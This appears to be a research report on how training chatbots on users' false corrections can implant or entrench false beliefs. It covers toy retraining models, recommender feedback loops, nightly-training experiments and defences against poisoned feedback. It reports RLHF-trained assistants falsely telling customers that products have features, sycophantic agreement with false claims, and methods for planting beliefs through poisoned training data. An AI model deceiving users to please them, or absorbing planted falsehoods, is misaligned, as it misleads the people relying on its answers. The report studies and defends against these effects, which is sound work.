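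An answer counted as a success only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the original model succeeded 9% of the time. After training on 100 claims, the rate was 65%, and after 10,000 it was 86%. The beliefs were still weaker than those produced by training on synthetic documents about a single claim, especially when a user objected twice.

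Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle of the network into words, to check whether the trained model still internally represented the claims as false. When the original model processed a false claim, words such as "wrong" and "incorrect" appeared often. In the trained model, they appeared about as rarely as they did for true claims. This suggests that the model wasn't just repeating claims it still represented as false, though the test could detect only the words the researchers chose to count.

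In a further stage, the researchers rewarded the model for using a claim without citing the prompt. This raised the belief rate but made it less reliable, because the model might have learned only to stop mentioning its source. Any developer who trained a chatbot to pass a test of belief would face the same problem.

When the original model went along with a false claim in the tag, it almost always said where the claim had come from. A model does something similar in an ordinary chat when it replies, "As you point out, the capital is Sydney." Rewriting and self-distillation both discourage this attribution because they train the model to answer without seeing the user's reply. Either method might therefore lead the model to state a claim as its own knowledge instead of attributing it to the user, but no one has tested this directly.

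### What users' corrections are likely to do

No published experiment seems to have trained a model on users' false corrections and then compared what it says with what it internally treats as true. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of training on users' satisfaction. It examined assistants in a simulated online shop, including some trained with RLHF to please users immediately.

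Before that training, a Llama-3-8B assistant falsely claimed that a product had the feature a customer wanted in 11.8% of cases where its information showed the opposite, compared with 67.9% afterwards. When the information was missing, the rate of such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The researchers also compared each claim with the probability the model gave it in a multiple-choice question, and found that the two were much less closely related after the training. They conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than mainly confused about it.

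This result is consistent with a model changing what it says while keeping its belief. But the assistant's prompt gave it the relevant facts in a table of product features, so the model had no long-held knowledge to lose. The result is better evidence about sycophancy and sales talk than about whether a model would forget that Venus is hotter than Mercury.

Most user objections seem to be bare assertions, such as "No, it's Sydney", with no history of how Sydney became the capital or description of its parliament. Slocum and colleagues found that using varied documents made little difference to a model's answers to direct questions but greatly increased how far it applied the claim elsewhere. They also typically needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents before a false belief began to appear. Scattered corrections of one fact would usually be fewer, shorter and less varied, so a reasonable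 guess is that they would change what the model says about Sydney more than what it represents as true. This is an inference because none of the datasets in these experiments came from people correcting a chatbot.

The guess is weakest for popular misconceptions, because these come with an explanation. People who think Mercury is the hottest planet can explain that it is closest to the Sun, and thousands of them will give the same explanation. The claim is also plausible, and plausible claims were easier to implant in Slocum and colleagues' experiments. The model may not discount anonymous users either, since replacing the respected institutions in the synthetic documents with invented ones, or with none, made almost no difference to what the models learned.

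The effect also depends on how the developer trains on the chat. Slocum and colleagues also trained models on synthetic conversations in which the assistant stated the falsehood with confidence. These conversations instilled the falsehood as well as documents did when the models were trained on both speakers' words, but less well when they were trained only on the assistant's, which is the usual practice. If a model rewrites its guide to Australia so that every paragraph assumes Sydney is the capital, the training example resembles one of these conversations more than it resembles the user's four-word objection.

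If false corrections leave the old belief in place, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' results raise the possibility that training on them causes wider misalignment. However, their models trained only on wrong answers, and false corrections would be a small part of any real dataset. Dilution still may not remove the problem entirely. They cite earlier work by Dubiński and colleagues in which models trained on a mix of harmful and other data showed no emergent misalignment on general tests, but did on prompts that resembled the harmful training examples.

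### Can later training bring the truth back?

Unrelated training probably won't reliably restore the true belief, since it left the false capitals in place in *Misinformation Without Triggers*. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) is more hopeful. It found that fine-tuning on unrelated rules could bring back a logical rule that researchers had erased from a network, largely by reversing the erasure. But the researchers had tried to delete knowledge without teaching the network anything false, so there was no false answer to displace.

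Training on the true statements works better, at least on direct questions. After 2,048 such updates, models that had learned false capitals preferred the true ones in 96.4–100% of comparisons. But when the same models answered the yes-or-no questions about lists of cities, the fixed rule found the right capital only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than picking one of the eight cities at random. Models that received the same correction without any false training reached 88.4%. A developer who checked only the direct comparisons would have missed this difference.

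After training that had replaced every true statement about a country's capital with a false one, three runs of one model lost the ability to answer that kind of question, even where the true and false capitals belonged to the same group and it made no difference which one the model believed. The models had no hidden belief in the false capitals, which came up on only 25 of 825 boards. When the training included false statements alongside true ones, which is more like a mixture of users' chats, the rule still found the right capital 82.7% of the time after correction, compared with 88.8% before.

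A model trained on a false claim can also repeat it without its most checkable detail. The same researchers trained models on real Facebook posts that said police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had actually taken some form of legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over fires allegedly lit deliberately. When asked for an account of the fires, the trained models asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183, and others said 13, 18 or 133. A search for 183 would have missed more than half of the answers that repeated the false story.

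## Do the errors grow over repeated rounds of retraining?

Users' chats with a retrained model can be used in the next round of training, so a false answer the model learned in one round can become part of the training data for the next. Errors can build up this way, depending largely on whether each round also includes information that the model's earlier answers did not shape. No one appears to have tracked a model's factual beliefs through many rounds of training on real users' corrections, so the evidence comes from recommender systems, simple mathematical models and a recent experiment on small language models.

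### Recommender systems

A recommender system, such as one that suggests films or products, learns from people's reactions to what it has shown them, so its choices shape its next training data. Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, give the example of two people who both like drama, but one also likes horror and the other science fiction. If the system happens to suggest a drama to both, they both rate it highly, and the system suggests more dramas. It never learns that their tastes differ because it never suggests horror or science fiction. Random suggestions would reveal the difference, but people wouldn't want to use a system that made them.

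Repeated retraining makes the problem worse. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 users and compared how much similar users' choices overlapped with the overlap under ideal recommendations. When they trained the recommender once, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. When they retrained it at every step for 90 steps, the excess overlap kept growing, and users got no more value from what they chose. The users who got the least value tended to be those whose choices had converged most.

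Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (*The Diversity Paradox revisited*, 2026) used the real purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers as the starting point for a simulation of two years of shopping, with the recommender retrained every month. They used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated sales were. It is 0 if every item sells equally well and approaches 1 if a few items take nearly all the sales. With one algorithm, SpectralCF, the coefficient ended at 0.71 when customers ignored the recommendations and 0.95 when they always followed them. Other algorithms had weaker effects, and the differences were small in a parallel simulation of music listening. Concentration rose more slowly as the months passed, which suggests it was approaching a ceiling.

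Each customer's purchases became less varied month by month even in the runs where customers ignored every recommendation, so the recommender did not cause all of the change over time. The simulated customers chose mostly from popular items and things they had bought before, which could narrow their purchases even without recommendations. Comparing customers who follow recommendations with those who don't therefore gives better evidence about the feedback loop than the trend over time does.

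Feedback loops can also affect minorities more. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, ran 20 rounds of such a loop on film ratings from 6,040 people, 28% of them women. The women's recorded tastes drifted further from their starting point than the men's did, and moved towards the average of the mostly male population.

### How far the comparison applies to facts

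A chatbot, too, gets reactions only to the answers it gives. This helps a model that always says Venus is the hottest planet keep that answer, because it gets no ratings of "Mercury". But once a model has switched to "Mercury", it gets no ratings of "Venus", and users who don't know better may thank it, so the error can persist too.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. A shopper mostly reacts to what is on the screen, but a chatbot user can type an answer that the model never gave. These answers include false corrections, but also true ones that could fix the model's mistakes. Facts can also be checked against sources outside the loop, while a recommender has little evidence of people's tastes beyond their behaviour. And a recommender has almost no data about a new customer, whereas a language model starts with beliefs it learned from a vast amount of text.

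Popularity also feeds on itself, because a system that favours popular items shows them more and so sells more of them. A factual answer doesn't become more common just because it is already common. If a model answers "Venus" 95 times in 100 and the next version trains on an unedited copy of its answers, 95% of the training examples will give that answer, and so will 95% of the new model's responses, apart from random variation. For that share to rise or fall steadily, something has to push it in the same direction each round. The two toy models below, which use invented numbers, show the effects of two kinds of push.

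### Toy model 1: a reward that favours the false answer

Suppose a model answers "Mercury" 0.1% of the time, and users' ratings give that answer a slightly higher reward than "Venus". As the analysis of ratings showed, each round of preference training multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by a fixed factor, so it adds a fixed amount to the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds). A probability of 0.1% has log-odds of −6.9, and 50% has log-odds of 0. Suppose each round adds 1 to the log-odds.

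Whether the errors grow depends on which version of the model serves as the reference. If the developer replaces the reference with the newest model after every round, the increases from each round accumulate. If the reference stays fixed, the calculation for each round starts from the original 0.1%.

| Rounds of training | "Mercury", reference replaced each round | "Mercury", reference fixed |
|---|---|---|
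| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 0.27% |
| 5 | 13% | 0.27% |
| 7 | 52% | 0.27% |
| 10 | 96% | 0.27% |

With a changing reference, the model is still right 98 times in 100 after three rounds, but after seven it is wrong more often than right. A developer who compared each version only with the one before would see small changes at first and might not add them up. The fixed reference prevents errors from accumulating this way as long as the reward gap and the strength of the penalty stay the same, but it also makes the model learn more slowly from true corrections.

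Seven rounds of retraining would take about a day and a half at Cursor's pace of one cycle every five hours, but three and a half years for a chatbot retrained twice a year.

A similar process can occur without an explicit reward or penalty. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a loop in which users pick their favourite among several outputs and the next model trains on the picks, as can happen with image generators. If users choose from a very large number of outputs, each round adds an output's reward to the logarithm of its probability, up to a constant, as in the toy model. Training for $t$ rounds is then equivalent to preference training with a penalty of $\beta = 1/t$, so ten rounds have the same effect as one round with a tenth of the penalty.

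Real users choose from only a few outputs, which slows the error's growth. If they choose between two outputs, and the reward gap is still 1, users who see both answers pick "Mercury" 73% of the time. The false answer then passes 50% after 18 rounds instead of seven. Early on, most pairs contain "Venus" twice, so few users can choose the false answer.

Ferbach and colleagues also prove that mixing samples from the original model into every round keeps the drift bounded, though not necessarily small. In the version of the toy model with many possible outputs, if half of each round's data comes from the original model, "Mercury" still climbs to 21% before it stops.

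### When users disagree

So far, all users in the toy model have had the same preferences. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) adds a second group that prefers different outputs. This group is meant to represent people whom a rival company pays to sabotage a model, but the mathematics is the same for sincere users who hold a misconception.

If the second group's preferences agree with everyone else's on the whole, the model still converges on what most users want. If they conflict, Wei and Zhang can no longer guarantee this, and output quality may rise and fall from round to round. Adding real data does not restore the guarantee by itself. The lack of a guarantee does not prove harm, but their formula can be used to work out what happens in a simple case.

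Suppose some users prefer "Mercury" and the rest prefer "Venus", equally strongly, with a reward gap of 1 in each direction and many outputs to choose from. Over repeated rounds, "Mercury" disappears if fewer than 27% of users prefer it and becomes the only answer if more than 73% do. In between, both answers survive. If 30% of users prefer "Mercury", the model ends up giving that answer 6.7% of the time, even if it started at 0.1%. The minority has this influence because its members pick "Mercury" whenever it appears, and the next model copies their picks along with everyone else's.

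If a developer instead fitted a single reward model to the same users, "Mercury" would win only 41% of comparisons with the other kind of output. Its reward would therefore be lower, and training would make it rarer every round. So copying what users choose can preserve a minority's error that a single reward model would remove, but it would also preserve a minority's correct answer when most users are wrong.

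### Toy model 2: users overwrite some correct answers

In the second model, the push comes from what users write. Each round, a share $a$ of the training examples on a question comes from a trusted source and is always correct. The rest are the model's own answers, but users overwrite a share $e$ of these with the falsehood. (Here $e$ is just a share, not the mathematical constant.) This resembles a pipeline that rewrites answers to follow users' objections. If $c_t$ is the share of correct answers after round $t$, then

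$$c_{t+1}=a+(1-a)(1-e)\,c_t$$

The first term is the trusted data. The second is the model's own correct answers that users left alone. The share stops changing when $c_{t+1}=c_t$, which gives

$$c^*=\frac{a}{a+e-ae}$$

The table starts with a model that is always right and lets users overwrite 2% of its answers in every round.

| Trusted share of the data | Correct after 10 rounds | After 50 | After 100 | Eventually |
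|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| 1% | 83% | 48% | 37% | 34% |
| None | 82% | 36% | 13% | 0% |

A small but constant stream of false corrections can eventually destroy a correct belief if nothing counters it. Adding trusted data limits the damage, and the level where the belief settles depends on the ratio of trusted examples to false ones. At 10% trusted data, a round of 1,000 examples contains 100 trusted ones and at most 18 false corrections, so the belief settles no lower than about 85% (100 out of 118). The model's own answers don't affect this level because they only repeat what it already believes.

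As with ratings, only examples about the disputed question count. For an obscure subject such as the village bridge, the bottom rows of the table may apply even if a developer draws 10% of all its training data from reliable sources. A short trial could also be misleading, because the table shows almost no difference after ten rounds between a model with 1% trusted data and a model with none.

This version of the model leaves out true corrections. Suppose that there is no trusted data, but when the model gives the false answer, users replace it with the correct one a share $g$ of the time. The correct answer then settles at

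$$\frac{g}{g+e}$$

If users dispute 40% of wrong answers and 3% of right ones, as in an earlier example, the model ends up right 93% of the time. At the rates Huang found when the assistant challenged the user, it ends up right only 55% of the time. In either case, a model that started out right 99% of the time and one that started at 60% would end up equally accurate, because after enough rounds accuracy depends only on how well users can tell right answers from wrong ones.

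That calculation assumes that users who object to a wrong answer always supply the right one, and that the developer applies every correction. In practice, developers filter corrections, and users propose many different wrong answers.

### What retraining settles on

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, offers a general theory that covers both toy models. Hardt separates the part of the training data that depends on the current model from the part that doesn't, and calls the second part the stable signal. For a question with two possible answers, let $h_t$ be the log-odds of the false one after round $t$. In the simplest case, retraining gives

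$$h_{t+1}=s+b\,h_t$$

where $s$ is the stable signal and $b$ is how strongly the current model's view carries over into the next round. If $b$ is between 0 and 1, the log-odds approach $s/(1-b)$ from any starting point. If $b$ is 1, the stable signal adds to the total every round and the model never settles. Toy model 1 with a changing reference is the second case, with $s=1$. With a fixed reference, $b$ is 0, and the original model's belief becomes part of the stable signal.

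The same equation covers the cases between these extremes, where the reference's log-odds are a weighted average of the original model's and the newest model's. With equal weights, the probability of the false answer settles at 0.73%. With 80% of the weight on the newest model, it settles at 13%, and with 90%, it settles at 96%. A reference that gives the original model little weight therefore offers much less protection than one that stays fixed.

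Hardt proves that when language models are trained on a mixture of real and generated text, the distance from the real data shrinks by the same proportion every round. In toy model 2, $(1-a)(1-e)$ sets that proportion, so with 10% trusted data the distance from the final level falls by 12% a round. Hardt concludes that a modest but steady supply of real data keeps training stable even when most of the text comes from earlier models.

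The theory is less reassuring for users' corrections, because the stable signal in the theorem doesn't have to be true. If some users insist that the capital of Australia is Sydney whatever the model says, their claim counts as a stable signal, and the model will settle on a blend of that claim and the trusted data. This is an inference from the theorem, since Hardt's examples of stable signals are things like the quality of a video. Hardt notes that even if clicks depend 90% on where a platform displays an item and 10% on its quality, repeated training can eventually rank items by quality. Similarly, a shared misconception could determine the model's answer in the long run even if it makes up only a small share of the feedback, as long as no other steady influence opposes it.

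Keeping old data slows these changes. In toy model 2, each round's data replaces the last, but a developer can instead add new data to a growing pool. Suppose the pool starts with one round's worth of correct answers and grows by one round's worth of chats each time. Users overwrite 2% of the answers in those chats, and no trusted data is added. By Hardt's formula, the model would still be right 92% of the time after 100 rounds, compared with 13% when it trains only on the latest chats. However, keeping old data also slows the removal of errors already in the pool. If 10% of each addition is trustworthy and the rest repeats the model's own answers, halving the remaining error takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed.

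Hardt's results assume unlimited data, perfect training, and that every relevant question keeps appearing in the data. The last assumption is doubtful when people choose what to ask. *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics* (Banihashem, Collina and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified model in which users adapt their behaviour to the AI and their prompts only partly reveal what they want. The developer retrains on whatever data comes in, without deliberately trying alternatives. The paper assumes that the AI and its users want the same thing, which should be the easy case.

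The system can still get stuck on a poor outcome because it never explores enough to find a better one. Banihashem and colleagues show that this can happen in every version of the problem they study, and that in some versions the system can end up worse than it began. Their analysis isn't about factual beliefs, but something similar could happen to a chatbot's beliefs. People who notice that a chatbot is unreliable about local history may stop asking it about the subject, leaving only those who don't notice. The corrections that would have fixed its mistakes then never reach the training data.

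*NOVA* (2026), a theoretical study of AI and scientific discovery, finds that a model retrained only on its own accepted outputs can lose the ability to produce an idea it could originally have reached. If retraining also draws on a fixed base distribution, the distortion stays bounded.

### An experiment with nightly training

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested repeated retraining in 127 runs lasting up to a year. The experiment measured how well small models did tasks, not what they believed about the world, and software simulated all the users. Despite these limits, it is the closest test of how errors in user feedback build up over many rounds.

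Most of the runs used Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights, in a simulated online shop called WebShop. Each day, the model tried to buy what 30 users asked for, and each user then reacted in words. A judge decided which attempts were good enough to learn from. At night, the model trained on the accepted attempts and recent ones from earlier nights by updating a small set of added weights. Kongsilp regularly tested it on 50 shopping tasks that it never trained on.

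The runs differed mainly in which judge they used. The first experiment compared four judges and a model that never learned, with five runs of 14 days each. One of the self-judged runs crashed. The models initially scored about 13 out of 100 on the exam.

| Who decided what the model learned from | Average exam score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The shop's record of the true outcome | 63 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 42 |
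| The model itself, from its own steps and purchase | 27 |
| The model itself, with the user's words as well | 23 |
| No learning | 14 |

The models that judged themselves improved almost as fast as those with the true outcome, reaching 55 by day 7 without the user's words and 45 with them, but then lost most of the gain. Kongsilp tested the last kind of self-judging for a year in five new runs. Scores peaked at 52 around day 6, returned to their starting level by day 14, and averaged 5 at the end, with three of the runs at zero. In a year-long run that used the true outcome instead, the score stayed between 55 and 64 from day 14 on.

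Hundreds of rounds of training therefore did no harm when the lessons were right. However, models with an imperfect judge could also retry failed tasks and trained on pairs of failed and successful attempts, while those judged by the true outcome did not. Some of the decline could come from that extra training.

### Polite users

The fifth judge was a separate small model that Kongsilp calls a feedback sense. It is given the user's request, what the user did next and what the user said, but not whether the task succeeded. It labels the user's reaction as approval, disapproval or unclear. It doesn't change during a run, so the model it judges can't corrupt it.

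The reader's first version did fairly well with users who reacted plainly, ending at an average of 40. Kongsilp then introduced users who behaved more like people and were sometimes polite about failures. In one case, the model bought nothing, and the user thanked it warmly for trying and left. The reader's second version gave this reaction the top score, so the model learned from a failed attempt. Three of five runs fell to a score of 3 or less after the first night, having each learned from one to three such failures, and never recovered.

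The third version first checks whether the user has given a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as success, down from 15.8%. However, it also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. The test was a little too easy, because Kongsilp had included a reaction almost identical to the one above in the instructions for building the new version. A much larger model that labelled its training data had still classified about half of the sarcastic and politely unhappy reactions as approval, so using a larger model would not necessarily solve the problem.

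With this version, four of five runs scored 53–60 on day 14, close to the 63 achieved with the true outcome. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single polite give-up on the first night. The other four then declined slowly, to 36–44 by day 30 and 9–22 by day 60, although only 2–10% of their lessons were failures.

Kongsilp doesn't know why the gains faded. These models learned from about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for those judged by the true outcome, so learning from too few attempts could be the cause. But the models with the first version of the reader had learned from at most seven attempts in two weeks, and most kept their gains for that long. Limiting a model judged by the true outcome to two attempts a day would help settle the question. The toy models can't explain the fading, because neither allows a belief to weaken when nothing false enters the data.

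### How much did the bad lessons matter?

Across 97 of the two-week runs, models with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). Kongsilp calls this partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures, so bad lessons can result from the collapse as well as cause it. Excluding the runs judged by the true outcome, the correlation was −0.61. Among the self-judging models alone, the share of failures was a weak predictor of the final score.

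The first night gives better evidence, because all the models started at about the same level. Of the 20 WebShop runs that used a version of the reader, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended at 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and that model never learned anything. These models learned from at most six attempts on the first night, so one failure could be a large part of their training. A single mistake would have less effect on a chatbot that a company trains on thousands of chats at once.

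WebShop also makes collapse unusually easy. The models learned little besides finishing the purchase. They bought something in 19% of exam tasks at the start, in 99% after training with the true outcome as judge, and in 4% in the collapsed runs. Learning to give up affects every task, and a model that never buys anything has no successes to learn from. A model that learns one false fact would still answer other questions correctly, and other users could still correct it.

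### Users who cannot see the mistake

The shop's users knew whether they had got what they asked for. A second set of runs used τ²-bench, a customer service benchmark in which a simulated customer might ask the model to cancel a flight. The customer sees the conversation but not the company's database, so it can't tell whether the model has cancelled anything. Customers often sincerely thanked the model for work it had not done.

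The reader interpreted the customers' thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. Over 30 days, models with 1.7 billion weights trained on these conversations went from solving 23% of all exam tasks to solving 4%. Models trained only on true successes also fell, from 23% to 13%, possibly because most of their training examples came from airline tasks, which were easiest for them. With three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The difference was much clearer on the airline tasks, where the models trained on true successes ended at 35% and those trained on customers' thanks averaged 2%.

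Someone who believes Mercury is the hottest planet is in the same position as these customers, so reading that person's reaction more carefully would only confirm the wrong answer.

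## Which defences keep false corrections out without blocking true ones?

A user who is wrong can react exactly like one who is right, so a developer needs something besides the reaction to tell them apart. Suppose a chatbot tells one user that Australia's capital is Canberra, and the user replies, "No, it's Sydney." It tells another that Kazakhstan's capital is Nur-Sultan, and that user replies, "No, it's Astana." Only the second user is right. Kazakhstan renamed its capital Nur-Sultan in 2019 and changed the name back to Astana in 2022, so a model whose training data ended between those changes would give the outdated name.

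The two replies have the same form, and each contradicts something the model believes. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that, to a model, a true update that contradicts its knowledge looks the same as a false one. A defence that relies only on the model's existing beliefs will therefore tend to accept both replies or reject both.

### Checking claims before training

The most direct defence is to look the claim up. A developer can identify the claim in the user's reply, search current sources, and keep the correction only if the sources support it. This would reject a correction saying that Australia's capital is Sydney and accept one saying that Kazakhstan's capital is called Astana, provided the sources date from after the city was renamed in 2022. The check takes at least one search per claim, and it fails when the sources are outdated or wrong, or don't cover the claim.

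As a model improves, a larger share of the corrections it receives are false, so even a good checker accepts a larger share of false ones. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of true corrections and 10% of false ones, and users dispute 40% of wrong answers and 3% of right ones (the invented rates used earlier). When the model is 95% accurate, 59% of disputes are mistaken. If every justified dispute supplies the right answer, 14% of the corrections that pass the check are false. When the model is 99% accurate, that share rises to 45%.

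A developer might save money by asking a language model to judge the claim without searching, but the model may be less reliable when it most needs the user's correction. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model choose between two revisions of a faulty answer, only one of which fixed the fault. The model chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it could also fix the fault unaided, but 72.2% of the time when it could fix the fault only with a user's feedback. The faults were artificial errors, and the requests were difficult and technical. The judge might do even worse on an outdated name, since it may have learned the same outdated name.

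### Using objections to find errors

A developer can also treat a user's objection as a reason to recheck the answer, and take any correction from a source other than the user. If the model said that Australia's capital is Canberra and a user replied "No, it's Sydney", the objection would prompt a search that confirms Canberra, and "Sydney" would never become a training target.

In their tests with artificial errors, Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured the drawback of ignoring the user's proposed answer by varying how much the feedback revealed.

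| Feedback given to the model | Errors fixed by the larger model | Errors fixed by the smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| There is a problem | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Reporting a problem without correcting it gave about a third of the benefit of a full correction. A developer who follows up each report with a search could recover some of the rest. But every answer in this test contained an error, so the results don't show how often a false report would lead a model to make a correct answer wrong.

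### Independent raters and limits on accounts

Another precaution is to have someone other than the user rate the answers, as Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about people who rate answers to their own questions suggests. Meta's work on BlenderBot 3x offers some indirect support, since crowdworkers' ratings trained a better reward model than a much larger set of users' ratings did. But independent raters cost money, and they need a source to consult because they may not know the right answer either. A rater who last read about Kazakhstan in 2021 would mark "Astana" wrong as its capital, and one who shares the common belief that Sydney is Australia's capital would mark "Canberra" wrong.

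Limiting how many examples each account can contribute on one question reduces the influence of persistent users. In the earlier example, where five users out of 100 supplied about a third of the objections, a limit of one each would cut their share to 5%. A limit also makes poisoning take more work. Hilel and colleagues used 200 poisoned examples to plant their claim about wags. With a limit of one per question, an attacker would need 200 accounts, or 200 questions different enough to escape the limit, to submit as many.

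Limiting how much each account can contribute on one question would not affect 200 sincere people who share a misconception. Limiting an account's total contribution would also cut off a local historian who corrects fifty different errors about one town.

### Filtering out hostile users

Soon after releasing BlenderBot 3, Meta researchers studied hostile feedback systematically in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022). They trained a small classifier to recognise unsafe messages using labels from simulated users, so they knew which users were trolls. In the main test, half the data came from trolls who reversed 80% of their labels.

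Their filters divide the data into parts. For each part, they train a classifier on the other parts and compare its predictions with the users' labels. One filter deletes each example whose label differs from the prediction. Another deletes everything from a user whose labels differ from the predictions too often, and a third combines the two methods. The table shows how often the final classifier was wrong on correctly labelled test messages. The last column is for "gaslight" trolls, who submit only unsafe messages that are hard to recognise and label them all safe.

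| Filter | No trolls | Trolls who reverse labels | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious examples | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Combine both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Remove exactly the troll data | 4% | 8% | 5% |

The combined filter removed most of the damage from ordinary trolls, but only 54% of the examples it deleted were troll data. Against gaslight trolls, the classifier did worse with any of the three filters than with none. Ju and colleagues suggest this is partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages. A false legend that nearly everyone in a village believes would pose a similar problem, because there would be few true statements for a filter to compare it with.

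Ju and colleagues also tested a softer method that gives each example a score,

$$\text{score}=\alpha\,f+(1-\alpha)\,g$$

where $f$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the user's label, $g$ is the average of $f$ over that user's other examples, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. On 527 real messages to BlenderBot 3, using the user's other messages in this way identified poor-quality messages better than judging each message alone.

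When applied to facts, the same score can rank a false correction above a true one. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, and a model gives a probability of 0.05 to both "Sydney" and "Astana". The model gives an average probability of 0.95 to the other claims made by the person who says Sydney, so the false correction scores 0.50. The person who says Astana lives in Kazakhstan and has corrected several outdated facts. The model gives those corrections an average of 0.05, so the true correction scores 0.05. Any cut-off between the two scores would keep the error and discard the update. User-level filtering works better against people who are abusive or who contradict well-established facts at random.

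With real ratings, removing users who seemed unreliable helped only a little, as the BlenderBot 3x project found.

### Screening chats with persona vectors

Harm filters miss most false facts, as Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' tests showed, so researchers have tried screening data by its effect on a model's activations. Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers use persona vectors for this. Their method scores a training example by

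$$s=v\cdot\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big]$$

where $v$ is the persona vector for a trait such as dishonesty, $a$ is the model's activations, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer in the training data, and $y'$ is the answer the model would have given by itself. A high score means that training on $y$ would probably push the model towards the trait. Chen and colleagues also tried the method on real conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, where models trained on the highest-scoring examples expressed the trait more than models trained on random ones.

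In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) compared Chen and colleagues' method with alternatives on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad. The bad halves included unsafe code and mathematics solutions with mistakes. Retraining without the examples that the methods ranked highest substantially reduced the unwanted trait. Chen and colleagues' method took 142 seconds per 1,000 examples, while influence functions, a standard technique that estimates each example's effect on the trained model, took 1,161. Kowal and colleagues' own method, which combines the two ideas, was the most accurate but about as slow as influence functions.

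Real chats are harder to screen than a dataset in which half the examples are bad, because the damage may not come from identifiable examples. Blank and colleagues used a related method to delete up to 60,000 preference pairs from the data that had made OLMo-3-7B more sycophantic. The method works well against other unwanted behaviours, but it barely reduced the sycophancy, which came from a small difference spread across the whole dataset.

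The formula has a more basic problem with factual corrections because it compares the training answer with what the model would have said. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that the more wrong an answer was, the higher it scored on dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism. A true correction such as "Astana" could therefore be flagged along with a false one such as "Sydney" if the model treats both as false. No one has tested this with true updates, but the possibility is a good reason to send high-scoring examples to a fact-checker instead of deleting them. The method also detects only the traits that a developer has thought to measure.

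### The agreement penalty

Changing the training objective can reduce the harm from bad examples that survive screening. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change that stops RLHF from making a model agree with false claims more often than it did before.

Let $\pi^*$ be the model that ordinary RLHF would produce, and let $p$ be the probability that the reference model agrees with a false claim in the prompt. Shapira and colleagues look for the model $\pi$ that is closest to $\pi^*$ among those that agree with probability at most $p$. A standard way to impose such a limit is to add a cost $\mu$ for agreement and minimise

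$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\mu\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[A]$$

where $A$ is 1 for agreeing answers and 0 for correcting ones. The solution multiplies the probability of each agreeing answer under $\pi^*$ by $e^{-\mu}$ and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. Since $\pi^*$ is itself proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{kr}$, setting $\lambda=\mu/k$ gives

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{k\,(r(x,y)-\lambda A)}$$

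The developer can therefore run RLHF as usual, but subtract $\lambda$ from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim.

To find the right size for $\lambda$, let $M_1$ be the average of $e^{kr}$ over the reference model's agreeing answers and $M_0$ the average over its correcting answers. Training with the penalty multiplies the odds of agreement by $(M_1/M_0)\,e^{-k\lambda}$. The odds stay where they were when this factor is 1, which requires

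$$\lambda=\frac{1}{k}\log\frac{M_1}{M_0}$$

If $M_1$ is no larger than $M_0$, RLHF would not increase agreement, so the penalty is zero. If every agreeing answer earns $\Delta$ more than every correcting one, the penalty is $\Delta$. With $k\Delta=3$, a model that agrees 10% of the time would come to agree 69% of the time without the penalty, but would stay at 10% with it.

Computing a separate penalty for every prompt is impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that holds agreement steady on average. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy when a model picked the best of several answers. Shapira and colleagues have not tested their own minimal version in training.

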